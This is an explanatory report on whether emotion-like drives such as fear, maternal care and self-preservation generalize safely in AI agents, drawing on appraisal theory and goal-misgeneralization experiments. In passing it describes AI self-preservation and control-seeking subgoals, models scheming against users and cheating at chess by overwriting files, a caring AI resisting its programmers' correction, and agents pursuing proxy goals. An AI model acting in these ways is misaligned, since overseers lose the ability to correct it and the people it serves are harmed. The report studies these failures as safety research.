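# Whether engineered emotion-like drives generalize safely in artificial agents

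## What emotion-like drives are and what safe generalization means

An emotion-like drive is an internal signal in an artificial agent that motivates behavior in some of the ways an emotion does. For example, a robot might have a signal that rises near hazards and makes it back away. An engineer might call that signal fear without claiming that the robot feels afraid. Some researchers, including the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton, have proposed giving AI systems such drives. They hope that an agent with the right drives will behave well in situations that nobody foresaw and that explicit instructions don't cover. Whether it does depends on how the drive works outside the conditions in which designers built or trained the agent. Appraisal theory, which explains how evaluating a situation produces an emotion, is the part of psychology that bears most directly on this question.

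### Appraisal theory

The psychologists Magda Arnold and Richard Lazarus pioneered appraisal theory in the 1960s, and Klaus Scherer and others developed rival versions from the 1980s on. In *Appraisal theories of emotion*, Moors, Ellsworth and colleagues describe appraisal as a process that assesses what the surroundings mean for an individual's well-being. They understand well-being in terms of concerns, which include needs, attachments, values, goals and anything else the individual cares about. The appraisal then changes the person's body, face, voice, feelings and action tendency, which is a readiness to act in a certain way, such as avoidance in fear.

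Moors and her co-authors illustrate this with a woman whose neighbor keeps her awake. To extend their example, suppose three tenants hear the same loud music through their walls at two in the morning. The first has an exam at nine, blames the neighbor, and thinks knocking on the door will stop the noise, so she is angry. The second has the same exam, but the neighbor has threatened him before and he doubts he can do anything about the noise, so he is afraid. The third works nights, is busy making lunch, and hardly notices. The second tenant fits Lazarus's pattern for fear, in which an event matters to the person, goes against their goals, and is hard to cope with.

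Theorists call each dimension of the evaluation an appraisal variable. These are the main ones:

| Appraisal variable | Question | In the case of the music |
|---|---|---|
| Relevance | Does this touch anything I care about? | Yes before an exam, no for the night worker |
| Goal congruence | Does it help or hinder me? | It hinders sleep, but would help someone trying to stay awake |
| Certainty | How sure am I of what is going on or what comes next? | It may stop at three or go on until dawn |
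| Agency | Who or what caused it? | A careless neighbor, or a faulty alarm |
| Coping potential | Can I deal with it? | A polite neighbor is easier than a violent one |
| Novelty | Is it new or unexpected? | The first party in ten years, or every Friday |
| Norm compatibility | Does it break a rule or standard? | The building may have quiet hours |

Most versions of the theory include the first five. Theorists disagree about the rest; Scherer, for example, includes novelty, while Lazarus does not. Lazarus used six dimensions and Scherer sixteen, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Emotion* (2018). In Scherer's model, as *Levels of Valence* summarizes it, coping potential includes whether anyone could control the event, whether the person has the power to influence it, and whether they could adjust to it if they had to. The answers can differ, since a person with a good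 roof can adjust to a storm that nobody can control.

*The Emotion Process* (Scherer and Moors, 2018) gives some idea of how widely reactions to a single event vary. More than 3,000 working adults in several countries imagined overhearing two friends say unpleasant things about them at a party. About 43% said they would feel anger, 38% sadness, 24% contempt and 14% good humor, while fewer than 1% chose fear. Respondents could pick more than one emotion from a fixed list, and the figures come from an unpublished manuscript, so the exact percentages deserve little weight compared with the variety of responses.

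Appraisal theorists say that the link between events and emotions varies, while the link between appraisals (how events are evaluated) and emotions is stable. This claim is attractive for someone designing a machine because, if it is right, an emotion can carry over to a situation where nothing looks familiar, as long as the appraisal does too.

The evidence for it is patchier than the theory suggests. One would expect people who feel in control of a bad event to attack and people who feel powerless to withdraw, but Scherer and Moors found few experiments that test this directly. In one early study, people doing math under loud noise were more aggressive when they had little control over the noise. One proposed reconciliation is that people fight back while they still expect some control and become passive after repeated failures. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also records an old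 complaint that much of the supporting data comes from asking people about their emotions. Their answers may reflect when they think fear is appropriate rather than what causes it.

Constructionists, of whom the psychologist Lisa Feldman Barrett is the best known, argue that fear and anger have no fixed signature in the brain, body or behavior. In their view, people assemble each episode from general ingredients, such as pleasant or unpleasant arousal, which they then classify as "fear". If they are right, an engineer who builds "fear" into a machine is copying a function that people group under that word, and there may be no single mechanism in nature to copy.

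### Why an emotion is more flexible than a reflex

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Theories of Emotion* distinguishes reflexes from emotions. A reflex is a direct response to a certain kind of stimulus, such as blinking at a puff of air, which happens whatever the person wants at the time. In an emotion, an evaluation comes between the stimulus and the response.

The response is also looser. On Andrea Scarantino's philosophical account, fear makes a range of actions more likely, all with the goal of avoiding something dangerous. A hiker who meets a bear may back away slowly, or get into a car if one is nearby. The concern (staying alive) is the same, but the action depends on the surroundings. If the bear is behind glass in a zoo, the concern calls for no action. This flexibility makes emotions look useful to people who worry about unforeseen situations, since a designer who could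 install the concern would not have to list the actions.

But an emotion is only as flexible as the appraisal behind it, and not every appraisal is a fresh evaluation. Moors and colleagues distinguish appraisals that a person computes on the spot from evaluations stored in earlier encounters, which a stimulus calls up from memory. Some theorists add a third kind, an unlearned reaction to sensations such as the ground shaking. A stored appraisal responds to resemblance to the old stimulus, whether or not there is danger. People who stand on a transparent platform over the Grand Canyon can judge it safe and still be frightened. A machine that has learned to associate certain sights with danger could go wrong in much the same way, and an observer would find it hard to tell its reaction from a fresh evaluation until the sight appeared without the danger, or the danger without the sight.

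### Drives, emotions, moods and displays

In psychology, a drive or motivation is whatever starts, directs and sustains behavior toward a goal, such as hunger. An emotion is a shorter response, triggered by appraising something specific, and it also motivates behavior, as when fear of a bear motivates someone to get away from it. A mood lasts longer than an emotion, is usually weaker, and often has no object. *Exploring emotional expression in invertebrates* treats mood as a running total of recent emotional episodes. A machine could have something similar if a signal from one task persisted into the next. This would be a separate safety problem, because the signal would make the agent react to things unrelated to the original trigger.

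An emotional display is emotional language or behavior, whatever produces it. Even in people, displays are less closely tied to emotion than they seem. The psychologist Alan Fridlund argued that facial displays are aimed at an audience, so an "angry" face signals readiness to attack and need not reflect an inner state. The connection can be even weaker in a chatbot. If a chatbot writes "I'm so sorry to hear that", the sentence alone is no evidence of an internal signal that would change what the chatbot does next. A drive can also shape behavior without ever showing up in words.

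None of this requires a view on whether machines feel anything. Animal researchers have long faced the same question, and *Tackling challenges in the study of animal emotions* describes one way to avoid it by using "affective state" for states that resemble human ones and may or may not be felt. Similarly, "functional emotion" in AI means behavior that is patterned on human emotion and mediated by an internal representation, without claiming that the system feels anything.

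### Where a drive can sit in a machine

The most literal way to build a drive is to write it as a rule. The programmer gives the agent goals, has it calculate a value for each appraisal variable, and ties the result to an action. For example, the agent might retreat if an event threatens a goal and its estimated coping potential is low. Some psychological theories are close to this form. In Rainer Reisenzein's theory, one mechanism produces surprise by comparing new beliefs with old ones, and another produces pleasure or displeasure by comparing new beliefs with desires. Roboticists have also borrowed from appraisal theory. *AppraisalCloudPCT*, an emotion model for robots used in autism rehabilitation, draws on Scherer's list of checks. Anyone can read a hand-written rule, but it responds only to the quantities its author included.

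A drive can also take the form of a reward. In reinforcement learning an agent tries actions, receives a number after each one, and gradually shifts toward actions that earn more. Reward shaping means adding terms to that number to guide what the agent learns. In a simple version,

R_total(s, a, s′) = R_task(s, a, s′) + λ · E(s, a, s′)

where *s* is the situation, *a* the action, *s′* the situation that follows, *E* the emotion-like term and λ its weight. A crude fear would set *E* to −1 whenever the agent comes within two steps of a hazard. The translation from psychology is fairly natural: *Emotion, Motivation, Reasoning, and How Their Brain Systems Are Related* suggests that appraising an event may come down to assessing whether it is a reward or a punisher. The catch is that the reward does its work during training. In the usual setup the agent afterwards runs on whatever training left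 behind, and although the designer can read the formula for *E*, nobody wrote down what the agent learned from it.

A language model may have emotion-like drives that nobody designed. Language models learn from enormous amounts of human writing, much of it by or about people who are afraid, angry or in love, and they form internal representations of those concepts. *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?* (Goldenberg and Gross, 2026) discusses work by Anthropic, whose researchers found 171 such representations in the model Claude Sonnet 4.5. The researchers tested them by steering, which means adding a chosen direction to the model's internal activations (the numbers it computes while processing text), and found that this changed the model's behavior. Goldenberg and Gross, both psychologists, still doubt that "functional emotion" is the right name, because human emotions reorganize attention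 and motivation over a period of time and they see no sign of that here, but for safety the causal effect on behavior matters more than the name.

### How a drive can fail off-distribution

An agent is off-distribution when it operates in conditions that differ from those its designers trained or built it for. Nearly every useful agent eventually operates in such conditions.

Training selects one function from a huge family by how well it scores on the training data. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) point out in *Goal Misgeneralization* that two functions can both score well on that data and behave very differently elsewhere. Which one training produces depends on the model's inductive biases and on chance, such as the random initial values of its parameters. So a protective drive that passed every test in training may be one of many drives that would have passed, some of them not protective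 at all.

Shah and colleagues show two of the ways this can go wrong in a single agent. The agent earned reward for visiting colored spheres in the right order, and it trained next to an expert bot that knew the order. When the researchers turned the agent's view upside down, it lost competence and got stuck near the edge of the map. When they swapped the expert for a bot that always took a wrong order, the agent moved around as skillfully as ever, but it used that skill to follow the bot. It kept collecting penalties, which it could observe, and scored lower than an agent that did nothing would have.

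This second outcome is goal misgeneralization. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) say it occurs when an agent trained on a reward *R* earns little of *R* in a new environment because it keeps acting capably but appears to pursue some other reward *R′*. Their CoinRun agent, for instance, ran to the end of the level and ignored the coin. To make "appears to pursue" precise, they compare how well two models explain the agent's path, one of an agent pursuing some reward and one of a device following a fixed policy without optimizing anything. The agent has misgeneralized its goal if the first model assigns the path a higher probability on average and the agent still earns little of *R*.

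They give two preconditions. Training must be varied enough for the agent to learn robust skills, and there must be a proxy that correlates with the intended goal during training but diverges from it later. Both are necessary, but neither guarantees the failure. Proxies have an advantage, though, because they are often simpler than the intended goal or rewarded more frequently. This is a concern for emotion-like rewards, which are added largely because they provide simple, frequent feedback.

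One of Shah and colleagues' examples looks a lot like fear that outlasts its cause, though they do not call it that. In a small grid world, an agent gains a point for each apple it collects and loses one whenever a monster catches it. Shields protect it but earn no points. Agents trained on 25-step episodes nearly always had monsters around, so collecting shields was sensible. When the researchers then ran these agents for 200 steps, they often destroyed all the monsters but kept collecting shields at the expense of apples. The failure was partial, since the agents did shift somewhat toward apples, and training on longer episodes fixed it. Agents trained on 100-step episodes had seen a world without monsters and behaved almost exactly like agents trained on 200-step episodes.

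In the remaining failure, the agent correctly learns the drive its designer specified, but the specification was bad. For example, a care robot might have a drive to reduce its patient's distress. If the patient hates taking her pills, the robot could calm her by hiding them, and more training would probably make it better at hiding them. Shah and colleagues distinguish flawed specifications from goal misgeneralization, in which the feedback during training was correct. The two failures need different fixes. More varied training helped the shield collectors, but the care robot needs a different drive, or a second one that can overrule the first.

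Confusing incompetence with a wrong goal can make things worse. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) gives the example of an agent that plans with an internal model of the world. Improving that model reduces incompetent behavior, but if the agent's idea of what is rewarding is biased, it then plans more effectively toward the wrong goal. The two failures are also hard to tell apart in practice. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) notes that a wrong goal often leads to incompetence in realistic settings, and that nobody could yet show conclusively that a system had learned a wrong goal.

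### What "safely" means

In this report, a drive generalizes safely if the agent's off-distribution behavior still serves the concern the drive was meant to serve, and does so without causing harm that a reasonable designer would have wanted to prevent. The first condition requires the same concern, not necessarily the same behavior. For example, an agent's "fear" still works if the agent drops its shields when the last monster dies, but not if it holds on to them. The second condition rules out the robot with the pills. Loss of competence counts as unsafe only where it can hurt someone, as when a self-driving car gets stuck on a railway crossing, but not when an agent gets stuck in the corner of a game.

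Safety in this sense is relative to a range of conditions. Shah and colleagues' agent could navigate unfamiliar obstacles and still fail with an unreliable partner, so a good result under one kind of change is weak evidence of safety under another.

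## The case for giving AI drives such as care and self-preservation

The best-known proposal to give AI an emotion-like drive comes from Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in physics for his work on neural networks. He wants developers to give their systems "maternal instincts". "We need AI mothers rather than AI assistants," he told a conference in Las Vegas on August 12, 2025, according to the Las Vegas Review-Journal's *'They're going to be much smarter than us'*. BetaKit's *AI godfather Geoffrey Hinton says we must convince AI* reported that he made the same case in Toronto in 2026 and called it "the best I can do here, so far".

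### Hinton's argument

Hinton claims that people won't be able to control much smarter systems by giving them orders. Rogelberg (2025), in *'Godfather of AI' says tech companies should imbue AI models*, quotes him as saying that smart AI will quickly develop two subgoals, to stay alive and to get more control. Both help with almost any task. An agent that books flights can't do its job if someone has switched it off, and can do it more easily if it controls the bank account. People may also be easy for such systems to manipulate. Boran (2026), in *AI's 'maternal instinct' reveals a narrow view of gender roles*, recounts Hinton's comparison with an adult controlling a three-year-old with sweets.

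The only case Hinton can find of a less intelligent being controlling a more intelligent one is "a mother being controlled by her baby". The baby can't force her to do anything, but evolution gave her instincts that make its crying hard to ignore. So he thinks developers should stop trying to dominate AI and should make AIs "care more about us than they do about themselves".

One objection is that a superintelligent system could presumably rewrite itself and delete the instinct. Hinton replies that most AI mothers "won't want to get rid of the maternal instinct" because they won't want humans to die. Similarly, a mother who loves her son would refuse a pill that made her stop caring about him, even if it let her sleep through the night, because she can foresee what would happen to him. Hinton allows for exceptions, and he expects the caring AIs to protect people from the rogue ones.

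One reason to give AI a drive such as care is that it might cover situations that no rule covers. In Crable's *Can we prevent AI from acting like a sociopath?*, Jonas Kaplan, a psychologist at the University of Southern California, says the difficulty with rules is that a model flexible enough to do useful things nobody anticipated can also do harm nobody anticipated.

The claim that orders will fail is the hardest of these to establish in advance. Rogelberg mentions research in which AI models schemed against their users' objectives or cheated at chess by overwriting the game's files. These cases show that a system can break rules in pursuit of a goal, but not that every method of control must fail. Hinton's proposal doesn't depend on that stronger claim. He has put the chance that AI wipes out humanity at 10 to 20%, and in Toronto he said he "optimistically" thought it was below 15%. At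 odds close to these, a safeguard that still works when AI disobeys would be worth having even if AI will probably obey.

### Machines with something to lose

Kingson Man and the neuroscientist Antonio Damasio would give machines the wish to stay alive that Hinton treats as a danger in AI. In *Homeostasis and soft robotics in the design of feeling machines* (2019), they observe that engineers usually define intelligence as the ability to achieve goals, and they ask "whose goals?" Nothing happens to a thermostat if it fails to keep a room at 20 degrees, but a lizard that can't regulate its own temperature dies. Biologists use the word homeostasis for this regulation of the body within limits compatible with life, and Man and Damasio regard feelings as the mental expression of how well it is going. They propose robots with soft, vulnerable bodies and a "meta-goal" of self-preservation, and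 predict that such machines would have their own source of motivation and function better across a range of environments.

In *Need is All You Need*, Man, Damasio and Neven (2022) acknowledge the obvious hazard of a robot that cares only about itself, asking, "Robots optimized for self-preservation — what could possibly go wrong?" They propose giving the robot more feelings so that it can grasp what others have at stake. In Crable's article, Damasio says that an empathic AI must behave "as if harm and benefit to others are occurring to itself". Christov-Moore, Reggente and colleagues (2023), a group that includes Man and Damasio, go further and call artificial vulnerability necessary for preventing "sociopathic" robots. They reason that a sociopath may read other people's feelings accurately and remain unmoved, and that a machine that only recognizes emotions and produces suitable replies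 would be in the same position.

The step from vulnerability to care is the weak point in the argument. Having something to lose gives an agent a reason to protect itself. To make it protect anyone else, the designer has to make its condition depend on theirs, as some experimenters have done with agents that share each other's bodily needs. But a designer who can do that could also reward the agent directly for the other's welfare, without giving it a vulnerable body. Man and Damasio might reply that a reward alone gives the agent no stake in the outcome. Even so, an agent with both drives will sometimes have to choose between its own safety and someone else's, and the argument from homeostasis gives no reason to expect it to choose the way Hinton wants.

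Man and colleagues tested the claim about changing environments on a small neural network that classified images, such as handwritten digits. They let the digits affect the network's learning rate, which sets how much the network changes after each example. Digits from 0 to 4 lowered the rate, and digits from 5 to 9 raised it. At regular intervals, the network classified a digit and then simulated two versions of itself on recent examples, one at its current rate and one at the rate the digit would produce. If the second version was more accurate, the network "ingested" the digit and its rate changed. During the experiment, the researchers kept swapping labels, so that every image of a zero, for example, would count as a nine.

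With no swaps, an ordinary network with a constant learning rate did slightly better than the self-regulating one. With 500 swaps in each pass through the data, or about one every hundred images, the ordinary network fell almost to chance, while the self-regulating one kept improving. When the researchers alternated stable periods with periods of frequent swaps, the self-regulating network raised its learning rate quickly when the swaps began but mostly failed to lower it afterwards.

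This is a real gain in robustness, but vulnerability may not have caused it. The network does well because it tries out two learning rates and keeps the better one, and an engineer could program that test without letting the digits affect anything. In the paper's pseudocode, the network's own guess about the digit determines which way the rate moves, so a misreading carries no direct penalty. The researchers also compared their network only with constant and randomly drifting rates, not with standard methods of adjusting the rate automatically. The experiment showed that skill at classifying images survived the change, but that skill is very different from concern for other people.

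### Empathy as a built-in objective

Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, replied on LinkedIn that Hinton's proposal was "a simplified version of what I've been saying for several years", according to TechSpot's *Godfathers of AI Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun warn*. LeCun's version, presented at Harvard in *Objective-Driven AI* (2024), is an architecture that can act only toward objectives people give it, within guardrails. The Decoder's *Geoffrey Hinton urges researchers to design AI with nurturing instincts* lists subservience to humans and empathy among the guardrails, along with many simple rules, such as not running people over and not swinging an arm near people while holding a kitchen knife. LeCun compares the guardrails to the instincts and drives of animals.

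One way to write the idea down is as a planning problem:

choose the action *a* that minimizes C_task(*a*), subject to G_i(*a*) ≤ 0 for every guardrail *i*

Here C_task is the system's prediction of how far it will fall short of its task, and G_i is its prediction of how badly the action would breach guardrail *i*. An emotion-like reward usually acts only during training, but a guardrail of LeCun's kind applies every time the system chooses an action. This is a considerable advantage for someone worried about situations the system wasn't trained for.

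The advantage is largest for the simple rules. A robot can measure how close its arm is to a person. To apply an empathy guardrail, it has to estimate how a person is doing, which it would probably have to learn from examples. In an unfamiliar situation, the guardrail would then still apply while the estimate went wrong. A planner makes this worse, because it searches through many actions and may settle on one that passes only because the estimate is mistaken.

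LeCun's phrase "simplified version" also plays down his disagreement with Hinton. He wants subservience built in, whereas Hinton thinks AI will be too smart to stay "submissive", as Futurism's *Mommy Issues* reports. If LeCun can build an architecture that cannot act outside its objectives, AI will keep obeying orders and empathy will be one safeguard among several. If he can't, subservience may be the first guardrail to fail, and safety will depend much more on empathy.

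### Human social instincts as a reward function

Neither Hinton's speech nor LeCun's reply explains what code would produce care. Steven Byrnes, a safety researcher at Astera, has spent years on that question. In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* (2026), he considers a hypothetical AI that learns by reinforcement on a set of innate rewards, as he thinks the human brain does. He argues that if people can bring about a good future, then sufficiently human-like AIs probably can too, so he looks for the parts of the human reward system that make people kind.

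Byrnes singles out two drives. Sympathy Reward, as he calls it, makes it pleasant to think that a friend is happy and unpleasant to think that a friend is suffering. Approval Reward is similar, but it concerns what the friend feels when thinking about *you*. It makes people want others to like them and develops into pride in being honest or helpful. Byrnes would leave out the corresponding drives toward enemies, which make people enjoy an enemy's suffering and pick fights.

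Byrnes thinks an AI with Sympathy Reward alone would ruthlessly maximize pleasure, for instance by strapping everyone to tables on heroin drips. Approval Reward pushes against this. In his earlier post, *Social drives 1* (2025), he notes that sympathy gives people some motive to slip a magical antidepressant into an unhappy friend's drink. Most people wouldn't do it, which he attributes to Approval Reward.

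The same post explains how a drive could reach beyond the things that directly trigger it. Suppose an agent gets a negative reward whenever it sees a big spider, but none when a spider is nearby and out of sight. At first it may avoid both situations because they resemble each other. Then it learns that unseen spiders bring no penalty, and that it can avoid the penalty by closing its eyes. Byrnes proposes that human brains avoid this by generalizing before they compute the reward, so that the thought of a hidden spider is itself unpleasant. Sympathy for a friend in another country would work the same way. If he is right, a designer who wants an agent to care about people it can't see has to make the reward respond to what the agent believes, rather than rely on the agent to generalize from a narrower reward.

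Byrnes doesn't assume that human drives, which developed in human bodies and cultures, would produce the same behavior in a machine. He also worries that the machine might draw its "moral circle" in the wrong place and be as indifferent to people as most people are to bacteria, or spend resources on the welfare of teddy bears.

Byrnes went back and forth for a long time on whether kindness depends on a rough balance of power. When he is tempted to say something dishonest, he pictures getting caught and feeling ashamed, but a superintelligent AI could invent lies that nobody would ever catch. But he also worries about lying even when the other person wouldn't mind, which suggests that his honesty comes mostly from pride in being honest. He also mentions Lee Kuan Yew, who had great power in Singapore for 30 years and, in his view, stayed "pretty sane and humble", though one politician is thin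 evidence. He concludes that some motives survive extreme differences in power, but only in a certain kind of setup.

His favorite plan for now is an AI that takes pride in working out the truth and telling people, whether or not they want to hear it. He writes of this plan, "I hate it and expect it to fail", but adds that the others he can think of seem worse.

### Whether a caring agent would keep its care

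Byrnes's work also helps in judging Hinton's claim that AI mothers would want to keep their instinct. Suppose an agent values a person's welfare and considers deleting its care for them. The person would probably fare worse without that care, so the agent keeps it. This is good reasoning for an agent that can foresee the effects of changing itself, but it protects a slightly wrong kind of care just as well. An AI that cared about people's smiles would want to keep doing so, and it would have a reason to resist programmers who tried to correct it.

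Suppose the drive is an unpleasant signal that fires when someone suffers, and the agent only wants the signal to stop. It could stop the signal by helping or by looking away. *Social drives 1* describes how people avert their eyes, decide that the sufferer is an enemy or doesn't matter, or persuade themselves that the person is fine. Byrnes finds it more puzzling that anyone ever pays attention to a suffering friend, and he suspects they do so partly because they like to think of themselves as compassionate. An agent with only the unpleasant signal would have a reason to get rid of its care. Hinton's claim therefore holds only if the agent cares about the person rather than its own discomfort. The two kinds of agent could behave identically in training if helping was always the easiest way to stop the signal.

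Care can also change without any decision to change it. Byrnes describes a dilemma for designers who teach an AI what is good by labeling examples. If they keep updating the AI on new labels, new technology will eventually create situations where the labels no longer match what the designers meant. If they stop, the AI keeps learning about the world, and its old lessons gradually lose their original meaning. He leans toward continuing to update, mainly because people already live that way.

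### Thagard's objection

*Empathic Solutions to Artificial Intelligence Problems?* reports that the philosopher Paul Thagard considers maternal AI implausible because computers lack the biochemistry behind the emotions that maternal care requires. Biochemistry certainly matters in animals. A BrainFacts profile of the philosopher Patricia Churchland refers to data showing that the hormones oxytocin and vasopressin mediate social attachment. Boran, who endorses Thagard's critique, adds that computers can at best simulate caring, and that a simulation guarantees nothing about what a system will do when its incentives change.

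A functionalist, who defines states such as care and fear by what they do, would reply that oxytocin matters because of its effects. If some other mechanism made a machine notice a child's distress, protect the child even to its own detriment, and keep doing so when nobody was watching, the child would be just as safe without the oxytocin. Man and Damasio take a similar view of feelings. In a passage that Nerdist quotes, they write that robots might benefit from "acting as if they have feeling", even if they never have inner experience in the human sense.

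For safety purposes, this reply is mostly right, but it means engineers must reproduce everything that hormones do to produce care, including keeping it stable. A mother can't switch off her hormones at will, but a company can retrain a model in an afternoon or release a copy without the care. So Thagard's point may still matter as a question about what would keep a machine caring.

*Empathic Solutions to Artificial Intelligence Problems?* agrees with Thagard's conclusion but argues that the problem goes beyond biochemistry, because simulated emotions are often strategic and real care is not. A con artist and a friend may treat you equally well for a year, but the con artist will stop once kindness brings no benefit. A functionalist can accept this distinction because the two would act differently in that situation. Good behavior in tests that reward caring is therefore poor evidence of care.

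### How far the maternal analogy reaches

A mother's care for her baby shows that a more intelligent being can put a helpless one first, but not that such care would extend to all of humanity. Many kinds of care grow out of "very specific and particular relationships", according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Presidential Column*. Evolution favored parents who looked after their own children, and a devoted mother may put other people's children at a disadvantage to get hers into a good school. An AI that felt that way about its user might harm strangers on the user's behalf. People are also not an AI's offspring, so a designer would have to deliberately build in the care that kinship produces in nature.

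Some of the limits of human care may not carry over to machines. *In praise of empathic AI* (2024) reports that ChatGPT, unlike people, doesn't tend to avoid expressing empathy for strangers. This finding only concerns displays of emotion, though, and ChatGPT gives up nothing by replying kindly to a stranger. Human care also extends beyond the family. Byrnes thinks the innate detectors behind it respond to faces, voices and charismatic animals, which may be why people love their dogs. But people also have their dogs neutered, so even sincere affection from a more intelligent species doesn't guarantee that the weaker one gets to live as it would choose.

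Boran objects that "maternal instinct" is a mythologized idea that poorly fits the varied realities of pregnancy and caregiving. Mothers get exhausted, and some neglect their children. The objection weakens Hinton's wording more than his argument, because fathers, grandparents and adoptive parents also care for children. Since their care doesn't depend on giving birth, it looks easier to transfer to a machine.

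The word "controlled" is harder to defend. A baby controls when its mother wakes up, but she decides what it eats, where it lives and which doctor it sees. The computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, a friend of Hinton's, publicly disagreed with him and called for AI that preserves "human dignity" and "human agency". Good parents hand over decisions as their children grow up, and the *Presidential Column* notes that teachers and therapists similarly have to balance guidance against autonomy. On one of his slides in Toronto, Hinton hoped that AI would want people to realize their "full but rather limited potential". In his picture the AI, as the mother, would judge how limited that potential is.

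## The case that such drives fail outside training

A sceptic can agree with Hinton that real care would protect people and still doubt that engineers know how to install it. The sceptical argument has four premises:

1. An engineered drive responds to a proxy for what the designer cares about.
2. Training rarely includes situations that separate the proxy from its target.
3. A capable agent eventually meets such situations, or creates them.
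4. In those situations the drive pushes hard in the wrong direction.

Suppose a company builds a robot to look after babies and gives it a drive to stop their crying. In the training nursery, babies cry because they are hungry, wet or lonely, and they stop when the robot feeds, changes or holds them, so the drive looks like care. Then one baby becomes too ill to cry, and the robot leaves it alone. Another has colic and nothing helps, until the robot discovers that a large dose of cough syrup makes babies quiet. This second failure is possible only because the robot is skilled enough to open the bottle.

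Other people can also create situations in which a proxy no longer matches its target. *Social drives 1* points out that you can manipulate anyone who cares about your wellbeing through the feelings you show or fake. People who fake distress convincingly would have a way to control an agent with a strong aversion to it.

Good training scores can almost completely hide a drive's failures outside training. In *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal*, Balogh (2026) built a tiny simulated world where people get thirsty and a "mother" network teaches a "child" network which actions are acceptable. When Balogh trained the mother only on what the child was currently doing, the mother's error was 10⁻⁶ on that behavior but 13 to 27% across all combinations of situation and action. The gap disappeared when Balogh also trained the mother on actions the child hadn't chosen, but that is much easier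 in a world small enough to list every action.

### Supernormal stimuli, cuckoos and sugar

Biologists use the term "supernormal stimulus" for an exaggerated trigger that gets a stronger response than the natural one. Herring gull chicks, for example, peck at the red spot on a parent's bill to get food. The Dutch biologist Niko Tinbergen found that they pecked more at a thin red rod with white bands than at a realistic model of a gull's head. In Western Australia, male jewel beetles have tried to mate with discarded beer bottles, which are brown and shiny like a female but much larger. A preference for bigger, shinier females probably did the males little harm before there were bottles. The bottles triggered the mating drive even though they were unfamiliar.

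Brood parasites exploit parental care, which makes them a problem case for proposals to build maternal AI. The common cuckoo lays its egg in the nest of a smaller bird, such as a reed warbler. The cuckoo chick pushes the warblers' eggs out of the nest, and the warblers then feed it until it is several times their size. Its rapid begging call sounds like a whole brood of warbler chicks. The warblers are still competent parents, but they are caring for the chick that destroyed their young. Natural selection can correct such a mistake when it is harmful enough, and many host species have evolved to throw out odd-looking eggs. Reed warblers, however, still usually accept the cuckoo chick.

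People evolved a taste for sugar and fat when both were hard to get. Now supermarkets sell them cheaply, and manufacturers test recipes to find the ones customers like best. Here, capable agents created the supernormal stimulus themselves. People also know what appetite is for, but knowing this doesn't make them want a doughnut any less. An AI could similarly understand what its designers intended a drive to do without being motivated by that intention.

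A designer can't simply avoid proxies. Langosco and colleagues cite earlier work that found agents with limited experience or computing power often get more of the true reward when they train on a proxy. For example, an animal would starve if it had to work out each meal's effect on its number of descendants before eating.

These examples show that a powerful optimizing process can produce capable animals whose drives track a proxy for fitness. *Humans aren't fitness maximizers* distinguishes two claims. The first, more modest claim is that people regularly trade genetic fitness against other values. The second, much more contested, is that the future wouldn't be particularly good if an AI's objectives included goodness only in the way human values include fitness. The beetles and the doughnuts support the first claim, but the second needs further argument.

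The analogy also can't show how often trained systems will fail. Biologists write about male beetles that try to mate with beer bottles because the mistake is striking, and they write less about the many that find a female. Evolution has no foresight, whereas a designer who thinks of the bottle can put one in the training environment. But evolution tested its drives in the real world for millions of years, and a company may have a few months in a simulator. It isn't obvious which difference matters more, so the better evidence comes from trained agents.

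### CoinRun

Langosco and colleagues first demonstrated this kind of failure in CoinRun, a video game in which the agent starts at the left of a level and dodges monsters and obstacles to reach a coin. The coin is worth 10 points, and nothing else earns any. They trained the agent on 100,000 randomly generated levels, always with the coin at the far right, next to a wall. When they moved the coin to random places, the agent dodged obstacles as well as before, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

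In *CoinRun* (2023), Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues repeated the training and tested their agent on 50,000 levels with randomly placed coins. It got the coin in 59.13% of them, only slightly more often than a crude policy of moving and jumping to the right at random, which got it in 55.50% because the coin is often in the way. The small difference may come from the trained agent's skill at staying alive. In one level, the agent jumped up and down against the right-hand wall with the coin in plain view behind it.

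Armstrong and colleagues also tested a fix called ACE, which examines images from the changed levels and proposes two candidate goals. After a person picked the right one, a retrained agent got the coin in 71.70% of levels. This is encouraging, but Armstrong's company is promoting ACE, and the method needed access to the new conditions.

Langosco and colleagues also looked inside their agent. It had an "actor", which chose the moves, and a "critic", which estimated how good each situation was and guided the actor's learning. The critic gave high values to the end of the level, and the presence of a coin made no discernible difference. When the researchers made the end wall permeable, the actor walked through and kept going right in all 114 cases where it reached the wall. An actor following the critic's values would have stayed there.

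The critic is the closest thing in this agent to an appraisal. An engineer who inspected it would have learned that the agent valued the wall, but would have mispredicted what the agent did next. Designers of emotion-like drives therefore have to check both that the internal evaluation is right and that behavior still follows it in new conditions.

Another of their games produced something more like hoarding. The agent collected keys to open chests, and only opening chests earned reward. Chests outnumbered keys two to one in training, so going after every key was sensible. When the researchers reversed the ratio, the agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, even though half of them were useless. Sometimes it spent the rest of the game trying to reach the icons in the corner of the screen that showed the keys it already had.

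### How much variety is enough

The CoinRun failure was easy to reduce. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin randomly in just 2% of training levels, the agent pursued it far more reliably, and more randomization helped further. Shah and colleagues found that an agent trained with coins anywhere in the rightmost fifth of the level could handle coins placed elsewhere too. The failure was harder to reduce in a maze-running agent that Langosco's team trained to find cheese in the upper right corner. It kept using location as a guide until they let the cheese appear across quite a large region.

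Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, explain why a little variety can be too little. Let α be the share of training levels where following the proxy can cost the agent true reward, and scale the rewards so that no level is worth more than 1. An agent that always follows the proxy loses nothing on the other levels, so on average

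loss ≤ α · 1 + (1 − α) · 0 = α

Real training stops a little short of the best possible score, by some distance ε. If α is no larger than ε, an agent that follows the proxy everywhere can pass as fully trained.

In experiments on three games, agents given ordinary training on random levels learned the wrong goal unless enough of the levels distinguished it from the right one. The share needed was about 10% in two games and about 1% in the third, so the 2% that worked in CoinRun isn't enough in every game.

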